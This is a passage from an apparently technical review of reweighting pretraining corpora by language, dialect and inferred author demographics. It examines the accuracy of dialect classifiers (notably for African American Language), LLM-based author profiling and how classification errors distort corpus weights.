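Each of these choices can be reasonable even when the total is badly wrong. If Galician writers produced 10 of every 100 such sentences, "Portuguese" would be the best guess for each one and correct 90 times, but the count of Galician sentences would be zero. The effect should be weaker on whole pages, because a longer text has more clues than the test sentences, which averaged only six to eight words. A small language can therefore gain text through false positives and lose text to a larger relative. A developer would have to check a sample for each language to find out which error is greater.

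### From a language to a population

Even when every label is correct, language is often a poor proxy for population. Suppose a corpus has 600 Spanish pages from Spain and 300 from Mexico, and all Spanish text gets a weight of 2. The pages then count as 1,200 and 600, so Spain still has twice as much text as Mexico, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. Weighting by language also can't correct imbalances between classes within a country, since lawyers and cleaners who write in the same language get the same weight.

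English is the hardest case, partly because so many people publish in it as a second language. About half of the English-language sites that Lucy and colleagues could locate were outside Northern America. English almost certainly makes up a larger share of the web than its speakers do of the world's population, so a language weight would reduce the share of all English pages, including those by authors in India. The regional weights calculated from Dunn and Adams's corpus would instead multiply text from South Asia by 8.6. To reconcile the two, a developer would need to know how many people in India use English.

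Such figures are uncertain, and they depend on who counts as a speaker. Suppose that 5% of people speak a language as their first language, that 18% speak it at all, and that it supplies 45% of the text. Its weight is 0.11 if only first-language speakers count and 0.40 if all speakers do. Counting all speakers includes bilingual people under each of their languages, so the population shares add up to more than 100%. Counting only first languages avoids this, but then authors who write in a second language count towards a population they don't belong to. The text shares are also doubtful, since Caswell and colleagues warn that published figures for each language's share of the web probably come from unreliable classifiers.

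A shortage of text can have several causes. Fedorova and colleagues found very little Bengali and Tamil in HPLT relative to the number of people who speak them. Some speakers may publish in English, and others may write their language in Latin letters. When Tichý and Libovický converted Russian, Ukrainian and three other languages from Cyrillic to Latin letters, fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID failed to recognise any of the five. They did not test Bengali or Tamil, but if the same happens with Bengali, giving it a high weight would multiply only the pages in Bengali script and miss those typed in Latin letters.

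A correct language label carries some information about the author. Most people who write in Icelandic live in Iceland or grew up there, and the same is true of Japanese and Japan. A label of English or Spanish doesn't identify the author's country, and no language label gives the author's age, sex or schooling. The author may not even know the language, because the page could be a machine translation. Kreutzer and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found machine-translated text in C4, a widely used English corpus.

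The parliamentary debates also included a few speakers from linguistic minorities whose language the classifier identified correctly. The test counted these labels as errors because they differed from the language of the parliament. A developer who inferred nationality from these correct labels would still have assigned the speakers to the wrong country.

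## Dialect identification and the misclassification of minority dialects

A developer who weights by language gives the same weight to Spanish pages from Spain and Mexico, and treats everyone who writes in English as one group. Separating these authors requires dialect identification, which classifies a text by the variety of a language it is written in. This is harder than telling languages apart, because varieties share most of their words and many sentences are identical in several of them. It is easiest when two varieties have different standard spellings, as American and British English do. African American Language (AAL), a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many, but not all, African Americans and by some other people, has no standard spelling of its own. Fewer than half of the web pages that the most widely used AAL classifier confidently labels as AAL contain any AAL.

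### Counting American and British English

*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms. Some pairs differ in spelling, such as words ending in -ize or -ise, and others are different words for the same thing. For each pair, the paper calculated the American share, which is the count of the American form in a corpus divided by the count of both forms. Across six pretraining corpora, the American share of spellings ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a collection of books, and was 75% in the web corpus C4. For vocabulary, it ranged from 61% to 75%.

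Many passages contain none of the listed forms, so the researchers also built a method that scores any stretch of text. It cuts a passage into runs of two to five words and looks up how often each appears in American and in British books. It adds up the evidence for each variety, giving more weight to runs that contain a listed form. On 1,500 news passages, half from HuffPost and half from the BBC, it chose the right variety 93% of the time. Because each variety came from only one outlet, differences in house style may have made the passages easier to tell apart.

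Nayeem and Rafiei conclude that American English is overrepresented, but they compare against an even split between American and British forms. The United States has about five times as many people as the United Kingdom, so a corpus matching their populations would have about 83% American forms. By that standard, only the book collection has too many American spellings. The conclusion makes more sense for the whole English-speaking world, since schools and newspapers in India, Nigeria, Australia and many other countries follow British conventions. But that means a British spelling does not identify a British author, so weighting by spelling cannot correct the balance between British, Indian and Nigerian authors.

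### How the AAL classifier was built

AAL has its own grammar and vocabulary. Speakers can leave out "is", as in "he woke", use "be" for habitual actions, as in "I be tripping", and say "finna" for something about to happen. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, wanted to find such language on Twitter without searching for a fixed list of words. They had no information on the authors' race, so they used the make-up of the neighbourhoods from which people tweeted:

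1. From an archive of 16 billion tweets sent in 2013, they took the 90 million whose coordinates matched a US census block group, an area with typically 600 to 3,000 residents.
2. They removed retweets, messages with links or several hashtags, and authors with 1,000 or more followers, which left 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users.
3. They looked up the shares of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the block group of each tweet, and averaged these shares over each user's tweets.
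4. They trained a mixed-membership model, which treats every message as a mixture of four vocabularies, one for each census group.
5. They collected 830,000 tweets from users for whom the model attributed at least 80% of their words to the African American vocabulary.

In the fourth step, the program goes through the words again and again, assigning each one to a vocabulary and updating its estimates. Apart from a small smoothing term, the chance that it assigns a word to group g is proportional to

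(frequency of the word in g's vocabulary) × (n_g + 10 π_g) / (n + 10)

n is the number of other words in the message, n_g is how many of those currently belong to group g, and π_g is the group's share of the author's neighbourhood. Suppose someone in a neighbourhood that is 80% Black sends a ten-word tweet. If none of the other nine words belong to the African American vocabulary, the second factor is 8/19, or 0.42. If all nine do, it is 17/19, or 0.89. The neighbourhood counts as much as ten extra words, and an average tweet had only about nine. For new text without a location, the researchers start from equal shares for the four groups, so the estimate depends only on the words.

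The researchers checked the vocabulary against earlier linguistic research. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAL pronunciation, 30 were at least as frequent in the African American vocabulary as in the others, and 13 were at least a hundred times as frequent. Three grammatical constructions, including habitual "be", were 9 to 14 times as common in the African American tweets as in a matching set of white-aligned ones. The Asian vocabulary worked badly. It included words from Spanish and other foreign languages, and its use correlated at only 0.29 with the Asian share of users' neighbourhoods, compared with 0.83 or more for the other three groups.

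These checks are good evidence that the collected tweets contain AAL, but they do not show who wrote the tweets. The researchers call the neighbourhood figures a rough proxy for an author's likely demographics. In a later paper, two of them hesitated even to call the collection a corpus of the dialect, because the model learns which words go with which neighbourhoods. A developer who wanted to reweight would also need to know what share of the population speaks AAL, but the census counts racial groups, which differ from the group of AAL speakers.

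### AAL in pretraining corpora

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran this classifier over 12 mostly English pretraining corpora, using samples of the four largest. They counted a document as AAL if that was its most likely label. The share of AAL documents ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, a much larger, lightly filtered collection. It was 0.07% in C4 and 0.03% in FineWeb. FineWeb-Edu, a baseline containing only educational pages, had 0.0009%. All of these shares are far below the African American share of the US population, even allowing for the many African Americans who don't speak AAL and for English pages from outside the United States.

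Three native speakers of AAL with training in linguistics then judged 1,054 texts that the classifier had found in C4. About a quarter came from a version of the corpus built without the usual list of banned words. The judges noted whether each text seemed to have been written by a human and whether it had any identifiable features of AAL. The table gives the share with such features.

| Classifier's probability of AAL | Documents in C4 | Share with AAL features |
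|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

Weighting each row by its number of documents gives an overall share of about 42%. Accepting only the classifier's most confident labels makes it less reliable here, although this usually makes a classifier more reliable. Many of the rejected documents were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. These lists probably receive confident labels because they can consist almost entirely of words from the African American vocabulary, whereas a person writing AAL mostly uses words that all English speakers use. Earlier studies often accepted only labels with a probability of 0.8 or more, which on C4 would select the least accurate labels.

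The rows add up to about 60,000 documents, but the classifier labelled 280,604 documents in C4 as AAL. The other four-fifths had probabilities below 0.5, and the annotators judged none of them, so nobody knows how much AAL they contain. It is also unknown how much AAL the classifier missed. The published shares are based on the classifier's labels, and the true shares could be lower or higher.

The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found features of AAL were probably not written by a native speaker. Of these, 70% did not look human-written. Others came from forum users who exaggerated the dialect, or from companies using it to sell things, as in the advertisement "Ball out by clicking the link below". The 51% is probably somewhat too high, because in an earlier study by several of the same researchers, annotators judged 21% of human-written AAL texts to be unnatural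 or not human.

Song lyrics are another large source. About 12% of the AAL documents in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with a hip-hop lyric, as did nearly 15% in the version made without the banned-word list. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds, because their lyric collection was incomplete and changed spellings hide matches. But a shared run of eight tokens can also be an everyday phrase rather than a quoted lyric. The classifier also labelled some Hawaiian Creole as AAL, since the two varieties share spellings such as "da" for "the", which were rare on Twitter outside AAL but are not rare in Hawaii.

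The annotators also judged 24.5% of the AAL texts in C4 to reinforce stereotypes and 28.9% to be inappropriate for a language model to produce. These figures are weak evidence because the annotators agreed no more often than chance would predict on stereotypes, and only slightly more often on appropriateness.

### What a weight would multiply

Suppose a developer takes 100 C4 documents that the classifier labels as AAL with a probability of at least 0.5. By the annotators' figures, about 58 have no features of AAL, about 21 have such features but were probably not written by a native speaker, and about 21 are the AAL by native speakers that the developer wants. Giving all 100 documents a weight of 10 makes them count as about 210 documents of AAL by native speakers and 790 of other material, including search terms, marketing copy and imitation. The ratio stays the same, but the other material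 now has ten times as much influence on the model.

Some of the 21 good documents will be lyrics. Hip-hop is an important part of Black culture, and lyrics by AAL speakers are genuine AAL, but they are a poor guide to how people talk to a doctor or write to a landlord. Giving them more weight would train a model to associate AAL mostly with songs.

The method also misses AAL speakers who write standard English. A lawyer who speaks AAL at home and publishes a legal blog in standard English will get the same label as her white colleagues. If the developer raises the weight of AAL and lowers everything else to compensate, her pages lose influence, although she belongs to the group the reweighting is supposed to help. The size of this loss depends on how many AAL speakers write this way, which the classifier can't measure because its only input is the text.

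AAL speakers may not want a model with more AAL in its training text. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. A model needs examples of AAL to understand people who use it, but training on more AAL may also make the model more likely to write in it.

### Filters that remove AAL

Dialect labels can only be applied to text that survives the earlier steps of building a corpus, usually starting with language identification. Blodgett and colleagues found in 2016 that langid.py, a popular program, labelled 13.2% of their African American tweets as non-English, compared with 7.6% of the white-aligned tweets. Nearly all of these labels were wrong. In a sample of 300 tweets that langid.py or Twitter's own identifier had labelled non-English, only three were clearly in another language.

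A year later, Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, repeated the test with four language identifiers on 20,000 tweets, comparing only tweets of similar length. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each identifier recognised white-aligned tweets as English than African American-aligned ones.

| Words in the tweet | langid.py | IBM Watson | Microsoft Azure | Twitter |
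|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 2.8 | 15.1 | 6.6 | 19.7 |
| 6–10 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| 11–15 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| More than 15 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | −3.0 |

The gaps were usually largest for very short tweets, which made up 41.7% of the African American tweets. The gaps were small for tweets of more than 15 words, and Twitter's identifier did better on the African American tweets of that length. Web pages are usually much longer than tweets, and the programs date from 2017 or earlier, so these figures provide little evidence of how much AAL a current corpus loses.

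More recently, Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on web pages from RedPajama-v2. Half the pages had an AAL probability of at least 0.8, and half had an equally high probability of White Mainstream English, their term for the variety associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters, including the language filter, gave the AAL pages lower average scores. They compared scores rather than removals, so the result does not show how many pages a corpus builder would lose.

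The test documents may also have been mislabelled. In C4, fewer than a third of the documents with an AAL probability of 0.8 or more had any features of AAL. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAL" documents in this test were lists of names and search terms, which a quality filter ought to score poorly. The researchers also ran the filters on collections known to contain AAL, and 11 of the 16 favoured conversation transcripts over lyrics and tweets, but that second test included no mainstream English for comparison.

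The clearest evidence of loss comes from C4's list of banned words. Filtering with the list cut the whole corpus by about 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million, but it cut the documents labelled AAL by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604. Some of the removed pages were offensive ones that the list was meant to catch, but reweighting the filtered corpus cannot restore the others.

### Texts that belong to several dialects

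The classifiers described so far look for the one best label, but a sentence can be equally natural in several dialects. Keleg and Magdy (2023), in *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny*, give the example of an Arabic sentence meaning "Where is the station?", which translators had written identically for 12 countries. If a test set records only one of those countries as correct, even a perfect classifier has to guess. Its highest expected accuracy is

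p_1 + p_2 / 2 + p_3 / 3 + …

where p_n is the share of sentences that are valid in exactly n dialects. If 60% of sentences are valid in one dialect and 40% in two, the limit is 60% + 20% = 80%.

The real overlap is greater than in this example. *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* (2025) reports that 56% of the sentences tested were valid in more than one of five regional dialects, including about 12% that were valid in all five. Even if the other 44% that were valid in more than one dialect were valid in only two, the formula gives a limit of about 68%. English has the same problem, especially in short texts. *DialectLLM* (2026), a framework for generating conversations in different varieties of English, adds further labels to a conversation when every dialect feature in it also occurs in another variety.

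Keleg and Magdy trained a classifier on tweets from 18 countries, and it chose the recorded country for 50.7% of the tweets in a separate test set. They then showed native speakers of seven dialects 490 tweets that the classifier had assigned to the speakers' country but that were recorded as coming from another. The speakers accepted about 66% of these tweets as valid in their own dialect, so most of the predictions counted as errors were linguistically correct.

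For reweighting, labelling a Syrian's tweet as Egyptian is an error even if an Egyptian could also have written it, because it adds to the count of the wrong population. The recorded country can also be wrong, because it comes from the user's location, so an Egyptian who lives in Kuwait counts as Kuwaiti.

One response is to let a classifier give several labels. In *Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification*, Mekky, El Zeftawy and colleagues (2026) trained a yes-or-no classifier for each of 18 countries, using tweets from the other countries as examples of text not valid in that country's dialect. Native speakers checked tweets that the classifiers had struggled to reject and found most of them valid, which showed that the existing data were poorly suited to training a multi-label classifier. The team then used GPT-4o and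 a second set of classifiers to produce multiple labels for the training tweets. A model trained on these labels reached a macro F1 of 0.69, an average that counts every dialect equally, compared with 0.55 for the best earlier system. Labelling by hand would be more reliable, but hiring speakers from nine countries to label 1,120 sentences cost as much as $1,700.

Multiple labels better describe a sentence that is valid in several dialects, but a developer still has to decide how to count it. Suppose 100 sentences are valid in both Egyptian and Syrian Arabic, and Egyptians wrote 90 of them and Syrians wrote 10. A single-label classifier might label all 100 Egyptian. A multi-label classifier would give all 100 both labels, and splitting each sentence equally would count 50 for each country. The developer would need information from outside the text to get the correct split of 90 and 10.

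Dent and colleagues argue that a program should take account of where a text appeared, because for very short texts and closely related varieties, the text alone often cannot determine one correct label. In an online group for learners of Louisiana Creole, for example, that language is far more likely than its share of the whole web suggests. The same reasoning applies to dialects. When a sentence fits two dialects equally well, the probability of each under Bayes' rule depends only on how common it is in that setting. But if the setting is a Syrian web address, the dialect label for such a sentence adds no information beyond the address itself.

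### Recent gains on national varieties

Classifiers for national varieties have improved. UniLID, the classifier in *What Language is This?*, learns how often each word or piece of a word occurs in each variety, then picks the variety in which the text is most probable. On DSL-ML 2024, a benchmark with 14 national varieties of French, Spanish, Portuguese, English and the Bosnian–Croatian–Montenegrin–Serbian group, it scored a macro F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.53 for fastText.

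Judging from the published averages, more than three-quarters of that gain comes from Croatian, Bosnian and Montenegrin, which had only 16, 16 and 4 test sentences and on which fastText scored zero. The average gain on the other eleven varieties is at most about 0.05. An older type of classifier, supplied by the benchmark's organisers, averages about 0.73 over the same 14 labels. It had an easier task because it chose only among varieties of one language, but a developer who already has a language label could use it the same way.

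UniLID scored 0.85 at distinguishing the Spanish of Spain from that of Argentina, but only 0.53 on French, with varieties from France, Belgium, Switzerland and Canada. Its advantage is clearer when there is little training text. In a test on 235 languages with five examples of each, it labelled 69% of texts correctly, compared with 10.5% for fastText. This could help with varieties that have little labelled text, though the test used languages rather than dialects.

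All 14 labels in DSL-ML 2024 are national varieties, so even a classifier that labeled every text correctly would not distinguish social groups within a country. For African American Language (AAL), Deas and colleagues still used the 2016 classifier in 2025, though it was trained on tweets from 2013.

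## Inferring age, gender, education and ethnicity from text

Author profiling means inferring characteristics of a writer, such as age or education, from the text. A developer needs it to weight a corpus by these traits, because even a perfect dialect label would not distinguish a 25-year-old from her grandmother in the same town, or a graduate from a neighbour who left school at 16.

A text can contain evidence about its author in both its facts and its style. A person who mentions "my grandchildren" is unlikely to be under 40, and facts like this support fairly reliable labels, but many pages contain none about their author. Stylistic features such as word choice, sentence length and punctuation are present on every page, but they differ only slightly on average between groups defined by age or sex, and they also depend on what the person is writing and for whom.

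### From word counts to language models

Researchers used to build a separate classifier for each trait. They collected texts by people whose sex or age they knew and trained a program to predict the trait from numbers such as word frequencies. PAN, a yearly text-analysis competition, set its first author-profiling task in 2013. In the 2018 task, entrants received 100 tweets from each author, and half the authors were women. The best program that used only English text identified the author's gender 82.2% of the time.

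*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could tell if an author was male or female from their tweets. It was right for 90.2% of 1,900 authors from the same competition, with no training on the task. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers could not access the official test set and used part of the competition's training data instead.

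Their main experiment used 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments. GPT-4 read each person's comments, reasoned about them, and guessed up to eight traits, which did not include ethnicity. Its first guess was correct for 85.5% of the labels overall. Accuracy was 97.8% for sex, 78.3% for age (usually meaning within five years), 67.8% for education and 62.5% for income.

These figures, now the standard evidence that language models can profile authors, come from an unusually favourable case. The researchers used only comments from 381 forums they had picked as likely to reveal personal traits. They did not know the writers' true traits, so two people read the profiles and labelled what they could infer. The test kept the 1,066 labels they felt fairly sure of, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible for 520 profiles and eight traits. GPT-4 was therefore tested only on traits that a human reader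 could work out. For age, only 120 of the 520 profiles had a usable label.

A 2024 experiment tested GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, on essays from dating profiles whose writers had stated their own traits. Given about 300 words per person, the model was right about gender for 86% of writers, ethnicity for 82% and college education for 79%, compared with baselines of 50%, 60% and 56%. For age, which the experimenters split at 30, it was right for 66%, compared with a baseline of 53%. But dating profiles are mostly about their writers, and accuracy for gender dropped from 90% to 80% when the experimenters switched to student essays on set topics.

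### How much comes from facts

Staab and colleagues also ran their Reddit comments through commercial software that deletes names, places, dates, ages, job titles and similar details, then tested GPT-4 again on five traits, including age, location and income. Accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the labels human readers had found easiest, and from about 78% to about 60% on labels that had required some inference.

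Stated facts therefore account for much of the accuracy in easy cases. But the text left after the deletions still contained factual clues as well as style. In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. The software leaves the phrase in because it is not a place name, but it still indicates where the person drives. The experiment shows that anonymising software misses many clues, but not how well a model would do on style alone.

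Ethnicity is easier to infer from names than from prose. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, tested language models on voter files from Florida and North Carolina, where people report their own race. The models classified up to 84.7% of voters correctly, compared with 68.2% for the standard method, which combines the surname with the make-up of the neighbourhood. Inference from names is useful for pages with a byline, but most extracted web text has no author's name.

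### Results from 2026

The best current test with self-reported traits comes from Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message that Llama-3.3-70B had flagged as stating the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model then guessed each user's traits from the remaining messages. The table gives weighted F1, the average of the groups' F1 scores weighted by group size, on a scale from 0 to 1.

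| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Classifier trained on text features | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (four brackets) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

The language model identified users' countries much better than the older kind of classifier did, partly because Brazilians write in Portuguese. It was hardly better at identifying age. It correctly identified 69% of the users aged 18 to 24, 35% of those aged 35 to 44, and none of the 59 who were 45 or over, so weights based on its labels could not raise the share of writers aged 45 or over.

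Zaman and Garimella also had data on education and income for 212 of the Indian users. The model scored 0.78 on education and 0.56 on income. Both scores come from a small group of online workers in one country, and such scores tend to be high when most of the group give the same answer.

Speech is a harder test because speakers are usually not describing themselves or editing their words. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) transcribed English podcasts and gave language models about 200 words by one speaker and 20 utterances by another. The models scored how likely the two were to share a sex, an age group or an accent (North American or other). The researchers report the error rate at the point where false matches and missed matches are equally common, so guessing gives 50%. When the speakers came from different episodes, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had error rates of 38% for sex,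 46% for age group and 27% for accent.

Comparing two people is harder than labelling one, since a mistake about either can spoil the answer. If a model labels each speaker's sex correctly with probability a, its judgement of whether the two match is right when both labels are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.62

This gives a ≈ 0.75, assuming the mistakes are independent. Within a single episode, where both speakers discuss similar things, the error rate for sex rose to 44%, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 68% per speaker. Some of the original signal therefore probably came from the topic of conversation.

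The result for age is less informative than it looks, because a model could not predict such unreliable labels well. SPARC's labels mostly come from software that analysed the speakers' voices. When three listeners checked 50 recordings for each trait, their majority view matched the software's sex label for 98% of recordings but its age label for only 64%.

### Six models and a seventeen-year-old

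*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) examines what happens when a writer's style doesn't match their age. It uses three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness, by a man of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The 45-year-old wrote about ice hockey tickets. The 17-year-old's answer is the most formal of the three. It discusses happiness as a concept with many interpretations and ends by saying he is content but unsure whether he is happy.

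Six language models had to match the three answers to the three authors. In a separate test, they estimated the authors' ages without options to choose from. Lee counted an estimate for the teenager as correct if it was within three years of 17 or was a range that included it.

| Model | Correct matches (chance is 33%) | Average stated confidence | Teenager matched correctly | Teenager's age correct, no options |
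|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 92% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 71% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 19% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 10% | 0% |

The models differ greatly, so a developer could not assume that any recent one would be adequate. But even the model that was best at choosing from a list of candidates usually got the age wrong without one, and a crawled page comes with no such list.

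Lee's data also show poor calibration, meaning that a model's confidence doesn't match how often it is right. DeepSeek V4 was on average 88% confident but right only 23% of the time. Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the correlation was weak (0.12). Three models were more confident when they were wrong. Keeping only the confident labels would improve accuracy little with Claude Fable 5 and reduce it with those three.

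The study has only three texts, and Lee chose them because they contradict the usual expectations. Running each model dozens of times shows how consistently it misjudges the same paragraph, but not how often it misjudges people. The study doesn't compare the models with human readers, who might also take the teenager for an adult. The signed originals have since been lost, so nobody can check the recorded ages. The study is good evidence that some models treat formal writing as a sign of age, but it can't be used to estimate their error rate on web text.

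### Why the scores do not carry over to a crawled page

Most of the high scores rest on much more text per person than one page provides. The PAN entrants had 100 tweets per author, and the ChatGPT histories averaged several hundred messages. Among users whose age bracket Llama eventually settled on correctly, it needed a median of 70% of the history to do so. In a test of recognising speakers rather than inferring their traits, Tsaprazlis and colleagues found that cutting the sample from 200 words to 50 raised GPT-5-mini's error rate from 28.5% to 35%.

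Customer reviews are closer to ordinary web text. In *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?*, Hung, Lauscher and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a small language model, to predict the gender and age group of Trustpilot reviewers. They used equal numbers from each group, so guessing would give an F1 of about 50. Averaged over five countries, BERT scored 62.7 for gender and 62.3 for age, even though the researchers had made age easier to predict by leaving out everyone between 35 and 45. A current model might do better, but much of the difference from Staab and colleagues' 97.8% for sex must come from the texts, because a review of a parcel service, for example, may contain nothing that depends on who wrote it.

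Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, found a similarly modest signal in single Reddit comments. Their simple classifiers scored 0.25 higher in macro F1 for gender, and 0.24 higher for being under 25, than a baseline that always names the larger group. With two equal groups, that baseline scores only 0.33, so a gain of 0.25 gives about 0.58, compared with 0.50 for tossing a coin. With unequal groups, both the baseline and the resulting score are higher. The researchers had also preselected the forums and traits that looked most promising.

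A developer could get more text per author by pooling all the pages of a personal site. This would help with the 2.6 million sites that Lucy and colleagues attributed to individuals, but not with organisations' sites or with an article that a reporter wrote and two editors rewrote.

Many pages therefore need the label "unknown", and language models do not always use it. *DAIQ* (2025) audits models by giving them questions that contain no explicit demographic information and checking whether they guess the author's traits anyway. It treats every such guess as a spurious correlation, which goes too far, since some topics interest one group more than another. A developer could use a 60% probability that a woman wrote a page if it were accurate. But when Lee asked for probabilities instead of a single choice, the models gave the correct author an average probability of between 25% and 61%, and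 the ranking of the models hardly changed.

### Weighting the people who fit the stereotype

If a classifier finds half of the women in a corpus, they are usually the women whose writing most resembles the writing it was trained to label as female. Their pages are therefore a less representative sample of what women write than the pages of a random half would be.

Zaman and Garimella's results show this. Llama correctly identified half of the 360 women and labelled 165 of the others as men. The researchers read 600 of its explanations for its guesses about age, gender and country, and found four recurring assumptions: people who discuss technical subjects are men, people with technical skills live in the West, people who write fluent English are American, and people with contemporary interests are young. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answers. In Lee's study,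 DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, more than any other model, and was still the least accurate. But Llama's errors fit the assumptions. It correctly identified only 53% of the Pakistani users, and when it named a country outside the four in the study, that country was nearly always the United States or Britain.

A small example shows what weighting does with such labels. Women wrote 300 pages of a corpus, 100 about programming and 200 about other things. The classifier labels 10 of the programming pages and 140 of the others as written by women, which is half of the total. The developer then doubles every page with that label:

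- Programming pages by women now count as 10 × 2 + 90 = 110.
- Their other pages count as 140 × 2 + 60 = 340.
- Programming falls from 33% of women's writing to 24%.

Women as a whole now have more influence on the model, as the developer intended, but the model is trained on a narrower and more stereotypical picture of what women write about. The same would happen to older people if the classifier recognised only those who write about retirement.

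Relying only on what authors state about themselves also skews the sample. A search for phrases such as "my husband" or "as a mother" rarely mistakes other authors for women, but it selects women who write about their families. Giving their text more weight adds material about husbands and children, while a woman who writes about tax law without mentioning herself gets no extra weight.

Raising the confidence threshold would probably make the selection even narrower, because the pages a classifier labels with the most confidence tend to be the most typical. A developer could check for this by taking a sample of texts whose authors reported their own traits, and comparing the topics of authors the classifier labelled correctly with those of authors it missed. The texts would have to be web pages, but the tests described here use chats, tweets, reviews and forum comments.

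### The cost of labelling a billion pages

Cost is a smaller obstacle than accuracy. A billion pages of 1,000 tokens contain a trillion tokens, about a fifteenth of FineWeb. If a model's price is p dollars per million tokens of input, then reading all the pages costs

1,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 × p = p million dollars

At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens for a small model, processing one trillion input tokens would cost $100,000. Adding a 200-token instruction to every page would raise that to $120,000. The model's answers would add little to the cost if it returns one word per trait, but a good deal more if it reasons at length first.

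In 2023, Staab and colleagues paid about $20 to have GPT-4 profile 520 people, or just under 4 cents each. Most of those profiles were no longer than a 1,000-token page. At that rate, a billion pages would have cost $38 million, or about $13 million after the price fell by two-thirds soon afterwards.

A cheaper way is to use the large model only on a sample:

1. The developer draws, say, 500,000 pages at random from the corpus.
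2. A large model labels them, which even at 4 cents a page costs about $20,000.
3. The developer trains a small classifier to reproduce those labels.
4. The small classifier labels the remaining pages on the developer's own computers.

Dasanaike trained small models on a large model's labels for names, and these models were more accurate than the standard surname method. The result may not hold for prose, because names are short and carry a strong signal.

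The small classifier can partly average out the large model's random mistakes, but it will learn stereotyped mistakes because they follow a pattern. If the large model labels most programming pages as written by men, the small classifier will learn that programming pages are by men and apply that rule to a billion pages.

### Whether demographic labels improve a model

A developer might accept these errors if the labels made the resulting model better. Hung and colleagues tested whether demographic labels help, using the gender and age data supplied with the Trustpilot reviews. They further trained a multilingual BERT model on reviews in four languages. One version learned only to fill in missing words, while two others learned at the same time to predict the author's gender or age group. The researchers then measured how well each version recognised the sentiment and topic of new reviews.

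In the gender experiment, most of the gain in the average sentiment score came from training on more reviews rather than from the labels. The original model scored 67.0, the version trained on the reviews without labels scored 68.0, and the better of the two versions trained on the same reviews with labels scored 68.6. For topics, the version without labels did slightly better (62.2) than either version with them (62.0 and 62.1).

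Some of the remaining gain could have come from the extra training in the four languages, because a multilingual model handles each of them less well than a model trained on one. Hung and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a separate BERT for each language. The versions with gender labels were now at most 0.6 points ahead of the version without, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the versions with age labels were behind on both tasks. When the researchers further trained the models on blogs and social media posts instead of reviews, scores on the reviews fell, which again suggests that training on the same type of text mattered more than information about its authors.

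Hung and colleagues did not test reweighting directly. They used equal numbers of texts from each group, and the labels gave the model an extra prediction task without changing how much each group counted. BERT is also very small by current standards. The study does show that a developer testing a reweighted corpus should compare the resulting model with one given the same amount of additional training on similar text without the labels. Without that comparison, Hung and colleagues would have attributed to the labels a gain that came mostly from training on the reviews.

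## How labelling errors pass into the weights

A developer who weights a corpus by group uses every label twice, once to count the group's share of the text (Q_g) and once to decide which pages get the group's weight. A wrong label can therefore change the size of a weight and give a page the wrong group's weight. If the developer knows how often the classifier makes each mistake, they can easily correct the count, but applying the weights to the right pages would require knowing who wrote them.

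### A worked example with 1,000 pages

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pages of equal length. Group A wrote 900 and group B wrote 100. The developer wants to raise B's share from 10% to 30%. With correct labels, B's weight would be 0.30 / 0.10 = 3 and A's would be 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78.

Two figures describe how well a classifier finds B's pages. Both come from medical testing, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* defines them for diagnostic tests. Sensitivity is the share of B's pages that the classifier labels B, here 60%. Specificity is the share of A's pages that it labels A, here 95%, so 5% of A's pages wrongly get the label B. A confusion matrix shows the resulting counts:

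| | Labelled A | Labelled B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by A | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Written by B | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

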